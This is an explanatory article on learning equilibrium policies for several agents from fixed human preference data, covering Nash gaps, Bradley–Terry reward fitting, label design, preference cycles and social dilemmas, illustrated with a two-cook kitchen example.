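# Learning equilibrium policies for several agents from fixed human preference data

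## Games, equilibria and preference data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody can specify that reward reliably. In preference learning, people instead compare two records of behaviour and say which they prefer, and an algorithm works out a reward that would explain their choices. With a single agent, maximising this reward is an optimisation problem. With several agents, each with its own reward, it is a problem of game theory, because what is good for one agent depends on what the others do. The usual aim is then an equilibrium, a set of behaviours in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

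Suppose two cooks share a small kitchen. Cameras have recorded several hundred of their shifts, and people have compared the recordings in pairs, marking which shift went better for the first cook and which went better for the second. An engineer must program two robots to take over the two jobs. She has the recordings and the marks, but she cannot run a trial shift. If the robots belong to different owners, she must also check whether either owner could do better by reprogramming their own robot while the other robot's program stays the same, because that owner would have a reason to abandon her plan.

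### Markov games and equilibria

The standard model of such a situation is the Markov game. It has a set of states (where the cooks stand, what is on the stove, which plates are clean), a set of actions for each agent, a rule that sets the probability of each next state based on the current state and all agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought the model into reinforcement learning and worked out the case of two agents with exactly opposed goals. Most theory on preference data uses a version in which play lasts for a fixed number of steps $H$ and all agents act simultaneously at each step.

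A policy $\pi_i$ for agent $i$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m)$ contains one policy for each of the $m$ agents, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. The value of a joint policy to agent $i$ is the total reward that agent can expect from the starting state $s_1$:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_i(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\right]$$

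Here $\mathbf{a}_h$ lists the actions of all the agents at step $h$, so each agent's value depends on every agent's policy. If the other policies are fixed, agent $i$ faces a single-agent problem. A policy that solves it is a best response, and its value is $V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1) = \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(s_1)$.

A joint policy of independently acting agents is a Nash equilibrium when every agent's policy is a best response to the rest. Learned policies rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers measure how far they miss it. The measure is the Nash gap, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write as

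$$\text{Nash-Gap}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1) - V_i^{\pi}(s_1)\right]$$

Each bracket is the most one agent can gain from a unilateral deviation, which means changing its own policy while all the others keep theirs. No bracket can be negative, because an agent can always keep its current policy, so the sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

A simpler version of the kitchen illustrates the formula. Each cook makes one decision per shift, whether to work at the stove or at the sink. Two cooks at the stove get in each other's way, and two at the sink produce clean plates but no food. When they split the work, the cook at the stove gets more of the credit. The rewards are as follows, with the first cook's listed first.

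| | Second cook at the stove | Second cook at the sink |
|---|---|---|
| First cook at the stove | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| First cook at the sink | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |

In the cell where both cooks stand at the stove, the first gets 1 and would get 2 by moving to the sink. The same is true of the second, so the Nash gap of this cell is (2 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 2. When the first cook is at the stove and the second is at the sink, moving would reduce the first cook's payoff from 4 to 0 and the second's from 2 to 1, so neither moves and the gap is 0.

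The opposite split is an equilibrium too, for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, each cook independently goes to the stove with probability 4/5. Against a colleague who does this, each place gives a cook 1.6 on average, so neither cook can do better by changing strategy. One split favours the first cook, the other favours the second, and the third equilibrium leaves both worse off than either split would. All three have a Nash gap of zero, so the gap cannot distinguish between them. Choosing the one that people would want requires a further criterion, such as a welfare function that combines the cooks' values into one.

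Now suppose the cooks coordinate by tossing a coin before each shift to decide who goes to the stove and who goes to the sink. Each cook's expected payoff is (4 + 2)/2 = 3. If one cook ignores the coin, the other still follows it, and so is at the stove half the time and at the sink half the time. The first cook's expected payoff would then be (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 for always going to the stove, or (2 + 0)/2 = 1 for always going to the sink, both less than 3. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint policy, possibly coordinated by a shared signal, in which no agent gains by switching in advance to a policy of its own. Formally, $V_i^{\pi} \geq V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}$ for every agent $i$ and every alternative $\pi_i'$, where the others keep to their part of the coordinated plan.

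In that definition, "in advance" means that the agent decides whether to leave before it receives its instruction. Some coarse correlated equilibria therefore contain instructions that an agent would rather disobey once it receives them. The coin in the kitchen does not have this problem, because a cook sent to the sink knows that the stove is taken, and 2 is better than 1. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the converse is false, so the coarse condition is weaker. Researchers accept it mainly because it is easier to compute. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in Markov games with unrestricted rewards, and their one computationally efficient algorithm aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead.

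### Why several agents need an equilibrium

With one agent, the Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process, and none of this is needed because "find the best policy" fully specifies the task. Littman recalls that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy, which no other policy beats from any state, and that at least one optimal policy chooses its action in each state without randomness.

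With more than one agent, there may be no single best policy, because the best policy against one opponent can be a poor one against another. In rock, paper, scissors, the standard example, a player who always plays rock loses to one who always plays paper, and every other fixed choice can be beaten in the same way. Playing each move with probability one third is the only policy that guarantees an average score of zero against any opponent.

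Littman also demonstrated this problem in a two-player soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. One player learned by Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, against an opponent that moved at random. It won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent, but only 26.1% against a simple hand-written player and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. A second Q-learner, trained against another learner of the same design, won 76.3% against the hand-written player but also lost every game to its own challenger. Two players trained to do as well as possible against the worst-case opponent won 35.0% and 37.5% against their challengers. Perfect play would have broken even, and Littman attributed the shortfall to incomplete training. The Q-learners' results against familiar opponents did not show how exploitable they were. The Nash gap measures this exploitability by a new best response.

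How useful an equilibrium is depends on how the agents' rewards are related. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) divides the field into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive settings.

In the cooperative setting, all agents share one team reward. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) studies this case with agents that each see only part of the environment. Here a best joint policy exists, meaning one with the highest team reward, and it is always a Nash equilibrium because any change that benefited one agent would raise the reward of all. However, a Nash equilibrium may not be the best joint policy. Suppose a kitchen earns 10 if both cooks prepare the new menu, 5 if both prepare the old one and 0 if they differ. Both preparing the old menu is an equilibrium, because a cook who switches alone brings the team down to 0. A Nash gap of zero is therefore too weak a goal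 for a team, and the natural target is the highest team reward.

In the competitive setting the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. With two agents, an equilibrium policy therefore maximises the reward an agent can secure in the worst case. For this reason, the overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also describes such games as a model of robust learning, in which a fictitious opponent represents uncertainty about the world.

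All other games have mixed motives, including the one with the stove and the sink. Game theorists call games with no restriction on the rewards general-sum. The two cooks both benefit from splitting the work, but their interests conflict over who gets the stove. They would not agree on a single quantity to maximise, and neither can rely on assuming the worst about a colleague who mostly wants the same thing. Equilibrium is most useful as a goal in mixed-motive games, where it is also hardest to compute.

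The setting does not depend on how many people give labels. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents MAGPIE, a method in which every agent has its own expert, who judges only that agent's contribution. The theory still assumes that a single true reward for the whole task underlies all the experts' judgements, so MAGPIE belongs with the team problems.

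### Fixed data and the Bradley–Terry model

In most reinforcement learning, the agent tries an action, sees what follows and adjusts. In the offline version, the learner has only a fixed set of records. A preference dataset consists of pairs of recorded episodes, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, each listing the states and the actions of all agents. Each pair has a label, or one label per agent, showing which episode was preferred. The episodes come from a joint policy, called the behaviour policy, which the learner generally does not know. They give direct evidence of how the environment responds to actions, but the dataset contains no numerical rewards, only the preference labels.

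The restriction to fixed data is a more serious limitation in games than it is for a single agent. Suppose the two cooks never stood at the stove together in any recording. To decide whether the split of work is an equilibrium, the engineer needs to know what the second cook would get by leaving the sink and joining the first. An interactive learner could try this, but she cannot order a trial shift. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that with fixed data it is generally infeasible even to verify that a proposed solution is an equilibrium, so they look for the candidate most likely to be close to one. How good a solution the engineer can hope for depends on coverage, meaning how much the data reveal about the policies that matter.

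Turning labels into rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $R_i(\tau)$ for the total reward of agent $i$ over the episode $\tau$. The probability that the label for agent $i$ favours $\tau$ over $\tau'$ is

$$P(\tau \succ_i \tau') = \frac{e^{R_i(\tau)}}{e^{R_i(\tau)} + e^{R_i(\tau')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i(\tau) - R_i(\tau'))}}$$

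The probability that an episode is labeled as preferred depends only on the difference in total reward between the two episodes. If the totals are equal, each episode is equally likely to be chosen. The larger the difference, the more likely the episode with the higher total is to be chosen.

In the table for the kitchen example, the second cook's total for a shift is 2 if the cooks split up, with the first at the stove and the second at the sink, and 1 if both crowd round the stove. For this difference of 1, the formula gives a probability of about 73% that the split is labelled as preferred. The first cook's totals are 4 and 1, and this difference of 3 gives a probability of about 95%.

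Under this model, noise in the labels lets a learner estimate how much better one shift is than another. If people always marked the better shift for the second cook, the marks would show only which shift was better. Because about 27 marks in 100 go the other way, the learner can invert the formula to recover the difference in reward that produced the marks, which is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or very nearly 1. Each label still gives little information, because it covers a whole episode, and any of the hundreds of actions in a real shift might have made the difference.

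### From comparisons to a joint policy

The standard pipeline has two phases. An algorithm first fits a reward function for each agent, choosing the one that makes the observed labels most probable. It then treats the fitted rewards as the true rewards and computes a joint policy from them and the recorded transitions.

In the kitchen example, the comparison above showed that the second cook gains 1 by moving from the crowded stove to the sink while his colleague stays put. That gain is his bracket in the Nash gap of the crowded cell. The first cook's bracket requires comparing the crowded shift with one in which she moves to the sink and he stays. From these two comparisons, the engineer can calculate that the gap is 2 without seeing any rewards. The same logic applies to games with many steps, but they need more machinery because a deviation changes which states the agents reach later.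 Nika and colleagues estimate each agent's rewards, derive high and low estimates of the resulting values, and then return the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. Using both high and low estimates is a form of pessimism that keeps a policy from looking good merely because the data contain little information about it.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, see practical advantages in fitting the reward and training the policy in separate phases. Fitting the reward is ordinary supervised learning, researchers can evaluate the fitted reward before any agent acts on it, and unlabeled episodes can still be used in the second phase. Bui and colleagues object that two-phase methods need large preference datasets and that a mismatch between the phases can degrade the policy. Their method trains a team's policies directly from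 the comparisons, but it relies on the team's shared reward, so it cannot directly replace the two-phase pipeline when agents' interests diverge.

### Origins of the problem

Learning equilibrium policies from fixed preference data draws on preference-based reinforcement learning and offline multi-agent learning. The first is older and concerns single agents. Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, with introducing it independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep neural networks in 2017, and it became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback once developers used it to train large language models. In offline multi-agent learning, Cui and Du, and separately Zhong and colleagues, asked in 2022 what a fixed dataset with rewards must contain for a learner to find an equilibrium.

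In 2024, Zhang and colleagues defined the task as identifying a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game from an offline dataset that contains only preferences, and described their work as initiating the study of this problem. Two years later, Nika and colleagues used the same formulation for the case where an attacker has tampered with part of the data, and still called research on the subject "remarkably limited".

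The 2024 paper proves theorems about equilibria, but its experiments test something narrower. One of its four test environments is Overcooked, a kitchen game in which two agents move about a grid and handle objects. Zhang and colleagues trained the agents themselves, recorded 960 episodes at various levels of skill, and generated the preferences from the true scores with the Bradley–Terry formula instead of collecting human comparisons. Their main learning method, a value-decomposition network, adds the agents' values into one team value, and they report scores rather than Nash gaps. The experiments therefore test whether a team can learn to cook well from comparisons. Only the paper's proofs support the claim that a learner can find an equilibrium between agents with different rewards.

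Much of the related work relaxes one condition or another. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) write that the extension of preference learning to multi-agent systems "remains underexplored". They train cooperating language models with a shared reward and collect new comparisons during training. Mu and colleagues claim convergence to a Nash equilibrium, but their experts also give feedback during training. A separate literature on Nash learning from human feedback also studies equilibria and preferences, but the players in its games are rival policies for one language model, and their moves are answers to a prompt. At equilibrium, a policy's answers win at least half of the comparisons with those of any rival.

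## What people compare and what their choices reveal

A preference label is a person's answer to a question comparing two recordings. When the recordings show several agents, the question may concern one agent's interests, the team's success or each member's contribution. The person answering may be a participant or an onlooker. Whoever collects the data chooses the question and who answers it before any algorithm runs, and because the dataset is fixed, nobody can collect new answers later.

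### Labels for agents, teams and contributions

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues and of Nika and colleagues assume one label per agent for every pair of episodes. An equilibrium between agents with different interests requires separate labels because each term of the Nash gap uses only one agent's reward. The number of labels therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents. The labels also don't show how large one agent's gain is compared with another's. If the cooks prefer different shifts, for example, their two labels don't show who would lose more.

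A team label takes less work to collect, since it needs one judgement per pair however many agents there are. Liu and colleagues use it for cooperating language models, with a human or an AI annotator choosing between two episodes of joint work. But a team label does not separate good work from bad within the team. *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three agents in which the judge rightly prefers one recording although the third agent played better in the other. A learner that imitates the preferred recording copies the third agent's worse play instead of its better play.

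*Decoding Global Preferences* (2024) tries to infer the missing detail from the team label itself, using a transformer network that models how the agents and time steps depend on one another. Kou and colleagues plotted this method's fitted rewards against the true rewards for one map in the video game StarCraft, and the two did not match. The evidence is limited to that map and comes from the developers of a rival method, but the difficulty is plausible because many divisions of credit are consistent with the same team label.

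*Dual Preferences-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (DPM; Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) instead collects two kinds of label, one comparing whole episodes and one comparing the agents' individual contributions. A language model supplies the labels, and Kang and colleagues report large improvements over their baselines in StarCraft tasks where the ordinary reward is sparse. According to Kou and colleagues, the contribution labels rank the agents' actions against each other at every time step, which requires $2T\binom{N}{2}$ pairwise labels per pair of segments for $N$ agents and segments of $T$ steps. Kou and colleagues' own design compares each agent only with itself in the other segment, which requires $N$ labels.

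| What the judge compares | Labels per pair (5 agents, 50 steps) | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's payoff in the two episodes | 5 | Relative size of different agents' gains |
| The team's result in the two episodes | 1 | Individual interests and contributions |
| The team's result, and each agent's play in the two episodes | 6 | Individual interests |
| The team's result, and the agents' actions against each other at each step | 1,001 | Individual interests |

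The last figure somewhat overstates the work. One ranking of five agents settles ten pairs, so the judge produces about 100 rankings rather than 1,000 separate answers. But somebody also has to write a detailed description of the environment for the judge.

Mu and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that ranking agents against each other presupposes that they do comparable jobs. It is hard to say whether one cook fried better than the other washed up. Their own method avoids such comparisons by using a separate expert for each agent. It needs as many labels as the one-label-per-agent design, but each expert judges the agent's contribution to a common goal. If the second cook is an excellent dishwasher who would much rather cook, the expert would prefer the shifts in which he washes up, while the cook himself would prefer the shifts in which he doesn't. The expert's labels are the useful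 ones for a team with one goal, but an engineer who wants to know whether the cook would stop washing up if he could needs the cook's own labels.

### Whose preferences the labels record

Whether policies form an equilibrium depends on incentives, so the rewards must be those of whoever could change each policy. If the cooks are people who choose where to stand, the rewards are their own payoffs. If they are robots with different owners, the rewards should reflect the owners' preferences. An onlooker's preferences can't substitute for these, even if they are sincere.

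Suppose the restaurant has an open kitchen, and a diner who likes watching people cook does all the labelling. He values a shift at 3 if both cooks are at the stove, 2 if one is, and 0 if neither is. The engineer fits these values and uses them as the reward for both cooks. Under this reward, both cooks at the stove is an equilibrium, because if either left, the reward would fall from 3 to 2. On the cooks' real payoffs, each gains 1 by leaving, and the Nash gap is 2. The engineer would also reject both splits of the work, which are the real equilibria, because the cook at the sink would raise the fitted reward by joining the other at the stove. The diner's opinion may still be a good reason for choosing one real equilibrium over another, but it cannot establish which outcomes are equilibria.

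Much of the labelling in this literature comes from onlookers of this kind. *MisoDICE* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to pick the better played of two StarCraft episodes from a description of the units' health and shields, deaths on both sides, positions, weapon cooldowns and actions. Mu and colleagues allow automated scripts or rules of thumb to serve as experts. Neither choice does any harm when the agents are a team and the labels are meant to judge how well the team did.

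Asking participants has its own drawbacks. A participant may have seen only part of the episode and may have a reason to label dishonestly. An owner may know what she wants from her robot and still misjudge a long recording of its behavior.

### Assumptions behind a fitted reward

Even labels from the right person determine a reward only under assumptions about how that person judges. Kaufmann and colleagues note that most work on preference learning assumes the reward of an episode is the sum of the rewards of its steps. This assumption fails whenever people care about the pattern of an episode. Suppose a cook likes to take turns, and prefers one hour at the stove and one at the sink to two hours at either. If the rewards per hour are $r_{\text{stove}}$ and $r_{\text{sink}}$, the mixed shift is worth $r_{\text{stove}} + r_{\text{sink}}$. This is the average of $2r_{\text{stove}}$ and $2r_{\text{sink}}$,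 so it cannot exceed both. No values of the two rewards can therefore fit the cook's preference.

The usual fix is to let the reward depend on history. For example, the state could include a record of who has already had a turn at the stove. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe work in which the reward depends on hidden states, and work that uses a transformer as the preference model so that the whole segment can affect the judgement. Drago, Mussi and Metelli, in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, study how preferences, utilities over whole histories and step-by-step rewards are related. Letting the reward depend on history complicates a game, because every agent's possible deviations must also take account of the longer history.

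A second assumption is that preferences do not change over time. Mu and colleagues formalise this as consistency, which means that the label on two fixed sequences of states and actions does not depend on when the sequences begin. They also require that reversing the order of a pair reverses its label. A judge whose standards drift violates the first condition, and one who tends to favour whichever recording comes first violates the second. In either case, the fitted reward averages over the judge's changing standards or the order of the recordings, and the engineer may be unable to detect this from the labels alone.

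The judge also has to be able to perceive what matters. A silent recording doesn't capture heat or noise, so an onlooker's labels cannot reflect them, however much they matter to the cook. A judge can also have too much to watch. Mu and colleagues give the example of team battle games, in which one judge must follow attackers, defenders and supporters at once. Overload tends to produce erratic labels, which leave a trace in the data. Missing information may leave no trace, because judges who cannot see the heat may all agree that the crowded stove was fine.

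### What the labels determine about the reward

Suppose all of these assumptions hold, and the Bradley–Terry model does as well. The labels still do not fix the rewards completely. It helps to write the model with an explicit sensitivity $\beta_i > 0$, which measures how consistently agent $i$'s judge picks the better episode:

$$P(\tau \succ_i \tau') = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[R_i(\tau) - R_i(\tau')]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

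Adding a constant $c_i$ to every total $R_i$ does not affect the comparisons, because the constant cancels in the difference. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) makes the same point about scores in general. This ambiguity does not affect the equilibria either, because each bracket of the Nash gap is the difference between the value of the best deviation and the value of the current policy, and both include $c_i$.

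A single constant is enough only if the comparisons connect the episodes. If the judge compared crowded shifts only with each other and split shifts only with each other, each group has its own free constant, and the labels do not show how much a cook gains by leaving the crowded stove. Steps shared by the two groups can sometimes supply the link, if an episode's reward is the sum of its step rewards. Pukdee and colleagues find that the number of comparisons a learner needs depends on both this kind of connectivity and the margin, which is how clearly people prefer one option to another.

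The scale of the reward is harder to recover because only the product $\beta_i R_i$ enters the formula. A large difference in reward with an erratic judge can give the same label probabilities as a small difference with a steady judge. The Bradley–Terry formula sets $\beta_i = 1$ by convention. In the kitchen example, a judge with $\beta_i = 1$ picks the better of two shifts 73% of the time when their true rewards differ by 1. A judge with $\beta_i = 2$ would pick it 88% of the time, and the fit, which assumes $\beta_i = 1$, would give a difference of 2. If the labels never disagreed, the best-fitting difference would be infinite. The fitted difference therefore measures how consistent the labels are, which reflects strength of preference only if every judge is equally careful.

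Multiplying all of one agent's rewards by a positive number leaves its best responses unchanged, so the set of Nash equilibria stays the same, but the size of the Nash gap changes. In the crowded kitchen, the two brackets are 1 and 1. If the first cook's judge is twice as steady, they become 2 and 1, and the gap grows from 2 to 3 even though the cooks want the same things as before. Adding up different people's fitted rewards has the same problem. If a judge is careful about some kinds of episode and careless about others, the distortion no longer scales the whole reward by one factor, and the equilibria can change.

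Barakat (2026), in *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback*, studies labels that show which of two actions is better but not by how much. Each player compares two of its own actions while the others' actions stay fixed. The answer may be wrong, but the chance of error does not depend on the size of the difference, so repeating the comparison reveals only the order. This order is enough to identify the pure Nash equilibria, in which no player randomises, but generally not the coarse correlated equilibria. Barakat proves that, when the action sets are compact, the only joint distributions that remain coarse correlated equilibria under every set of payoffs consistent with the comparisons are mixtures of pure Nash equilibria.

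In the kitchen example, suppose a signal sends both cooks to the stove half the time and splits them between the stove and the sink the other half, with each of the two splits used a quarter of the time. Following the signal gives the first cook ½ × 1 + ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 2 = 2, while always going to the stove would give 1.75 and always going to the sink 1.5. The same is true for the second cook by symmetry, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If the payoff for working at the sink beside a colleague at the stove rises from 2 to 3.5, the payoffs stay in the same order (0, 1, 3.5, 4), so no error-free comparison changes. But following the signal now gives 2.375 and always going to the sink gives 2.625, so the arrangement is no longer a coarse correlated equilibrium. Both splits are still equilibria. In the equilibrium where the cooks randomise independently, the probability of going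 to the stove falls from 80% to about 62%.

So an algorithm that looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, such as the efficient one by Nika and colleagues, needs the sizes of people's preferences as well as their order. The sizes come from the assumption that people make more mistakes when two episodes are closer in value.

### Preference cycles and other failures of Bradley–Terry

Some patterns of labels fit no reward at all. Let three people rank three shifts, A, B and C:

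| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | A | B | C |
| Second person | B | C | A |
| Third person | C | A | B |

Suppose three annotators each rank A, B and C consistently, but two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each label comes from one annotator chosen at random, each of these preferences has probability 2/3. A reward that agreed with the majorities would need $R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A)$, which is impossible. The cycle arises only from pooling the annotators' labels. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example of the same pattern. Cycles can arise this way when a pool of annotators labels on an agent's behalf, but not when each agent has a single judge.

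Cycles are the extreme case of preferences that Bradley–Terry cannot fit, but it can also fail when the majorities form a consistent ranking. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that A beats B are $e^{R(A)-R(B)}$, so the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to exactly 1. In the cycle they multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Now suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Under the model, A must then beat C 88% of the time. If people chose A over C only 75% of the time, the majorities would still rank A first, B second and C third, but the model could not fit all three percentages.

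What does the standard fit produce then? Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, it chooses the reward that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\{\tau,\tau'\}\sim\tilde P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(\tau\succ\tau')\,\big\|\,\sigma(R(\tau)-R(\tau'))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\omega$ is the real probability of preferring $\tau$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model's probability predicts $\omega$. The average weights each pair by $\tilde P$, its frequency in the data. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the minimum is zero and the fit recovers the real probabilities on the pairs that occur. Otherwise, the fit trades off errors across pairs, giving more weight to those that occur often.

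If the dataset contains equal numbers of all three comparisons between the shifts, the model gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. Suppose instead that the dataset contains no comparisons of C with A. The model then fits the other two pairs perfectly, with A's reward $\ln 2$ above B's and B's $\ln 2$ above C's. A's reward is therefore $\ln 4$ above C's, and the model predicts that people prefer A to C 80% of the time, when they actually prefer C two times out of three. Leaving out a different pair would have given a different shift the highest reward. Because the data is fixed, the engineer cannot collect the missing comparisons, and the perfect fit on the pairs she has does not reveal the error.

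A good fit can also mislead because of how the pairs were collected. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry form holds automatically if the preferred and rejected items in each pair are drawn independently from separate sources. They point out that a data collector can arrange this by using one generator for good examples and another for bad ones. If the engineer took winners from a skilled crew's recordings and losers from a clumsy crew's, the fitted score of a shift would be the logarithm of how much more often the skilled crew produces it than the clumsy crew does. The model would fit, and the score would indicate which crew probably worked the shift, but it would not show whether anyone preferred the result.

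It is less clear how often real preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model badly enough to matter. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that people make intransitive choices. They also suggest that the accuracy of fitted Bradley–Terry models, around 70% in practice, points to a poor match. The second argument is weak because noise in the labels limits the accuracy of even the true model. If the typical difference in reward is 1, the true model predicts only 73% of labels correctly.

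They also trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a model that reads both answers together, using the same data and the same starting network. The second model was more accurate on reasoning questions, scoring 80.7% against 74.2% with a small base model and 94.8% against 87.8% with a larger one. In the other three categories, the two were within two points of each other. Forcing every answer to have its own score can therefore reduce accuracy. The underlying preferences were not necessarily cyclic, though, since reading two answers side by side may simply make errors easier to spot.

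### Rival policies competing for approval

Nash learning from human feedback responds to cycles by giving up the reward. Munos and colleagues train a preference model $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ that takes two answers to a prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its most successful rival:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

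This is a two-player constant-sum game, since the two policies' shares of approval always add up to one. In the cycle of A, B and C, the solution is to pick each with probability 1/3. Always picking the same one loses two-thirds of comparisons against one of the others, while the even mixture wins half of its comparisons against any opponent.

The mixture also changes less when the population changes. In another of their examples, three types of people have preferences that form a cycle when pooled. If one type makes up 31.3% of the population and the others 34.3% each, the policy with the highest fitted reward always gives the same answer. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, that policy switches entirely to a different answer, while the equilibrium policy's probabilities stay within a few percentage points of one third. This stability is attractive in a system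 that serves a divided public, but a policy that randomises between three contested options may be less attractive to someone who wants one reliable plan.

Even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right, the policy with the higher average reward can be the one people prefer less often. Munos and colleagues take three answers with rewards 0, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 2$, and suppose that a constraint makes the policy use the first answer twice as often as the second. Mixing those two gives an average reward of about 0.73, against 0.69 for always using the third. Yet people would prefer the third in 50 comparisons out of 99. The second answer's large reward raises the mixture's average, but the preference rate depends only on how often the mixture wins, not by how much.

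Ye and colleagues work out a version for fixed data. Their algorithm fits a preference model to the recorded comparisons and keeps every candidate model whose predictions on those comparisons are close to the best one's. For each policy it then finds the rival and the retained model that together make the policy look worst, and it returns the policy for which this worst case is best. This is pessimism applied to the preferences themselves. A penalty also discourages policies that stray far from the starting language model. With high probability, the result falls short of the equilibrium by at most

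$$4\beta\sqrt{C/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\beta$ (unrelated to the judge's sensitivity above) grows slowly with the number of candidate models. Four times as much data halves the bound. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the dataset covers contests between the equilibrium policy and every possible rival, and Ye and colleagues note its resemblance to unilateral coverage in Markov games. They doubt that real datasets for language models meet the condition. Between two versions of Google's Gemma model, one of which could supply data for training the other, they measured an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 456.4, where zero would mean identical behaviour.

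This equilibrium shares its vocabulary with the cooks' example but applies to a different problem. Munos and colleagues' two players are candidates for a single job. Only one will be deployed, and a deviation means putting forward a different candidate. If the engineer applied the method to whole shifts, each player would be a complete plan for both cooks, and the judge would choose between plans. With the diner as judge, the winning plan would send both cooks to the stove, even though either cook would gain by switching to the sink. Conversely, the equilibrium in which the cooks randomise independently is stable between them, but it would lose to an agreed split if they were the judges. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even the cook who gets the sink would label the agreed split as better about 60% of the time.

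The engineer also cannot simply replace each cook's reward with a general preference model, because best responses and the Nash gap both require numerical values. If the second cook's labels form a cycle over three responses to the first cook, none of the three is best, and no number measures what he would gain by switching.

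## Choosing between individual and collective objectives

Even if the labels come from the right people and the fitted rewards are accurate, the engineer still has to decide what the two robots should aim for. If each robot pursues its own owner's reward, they can end up in an equilibrium that both owners dislike. If both pursue a collective goal, an owner may gain by reprogramming their robot. To define a collective goal, the engineer also has to weigh one owner's reward against the other's, which is hard to do from preference comparisons.

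### An equilibrium that is bad for everyone

The two cooks also share a worktop. After each job, a cook can clean it or leave the mess. If both clean, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cleans, that cook does the work of both and gets 0, while the other saves time and gets 5.

| | Second cook cleans | Second cook leaves the mess |
|---|---|---|
| First cook cleans | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
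| First cook leaves the mess | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cleaning is cooperating and leaving the mess is defecting. A cook gets more by defecting whatever his colleague does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It gives each cook 1, when both could have 3. A shared signal doesn't change this, because a cook who ignored it and always left the mess would gain whenever it told him to clean. Mutual defection is therefore also the only coarse correlated equilibrium. The Nash gap is 0 when both cooks defect and 4 when both cooperate, so an algorithm that minimises the gap will choose mutual defection, and will do so more reliably with better data.

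One remedy is to change what each robot maximises. Let each agent's reward be a blend of its own reward and the average:

$$\tilde r_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\,\frac{r_1+r_2}{2}$$

At λ = 0 each agent is selfish, and at λ = 1 they share a team reward. When both cooks do the same thing, their rewards are equal and blending changes nothing. When only one cleans, the average is 2.5, so the blended reward is 2.5λ for the cook who cleans and 5 − 2.5λ for the other. Two comparisons then determine the equilibria:

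- If the colleague cleans, cleaning is better when 3 > 5 − 2.5λ, which means λ > 0.8.
- If the colleague leaves the mess, cleaning is better when 2.5λ > 1, which means λ > 0.4.

When λ is below 0.4, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. Above 0.8, both cooks clean. Between 0.4 and 0.8, each cook's best response is to do the opposite of the other, so there are two equilibria in which one cook cleans and the other doesn't. In a third equilibrium, each cook independently cleans with probability 2.5λ − 1.

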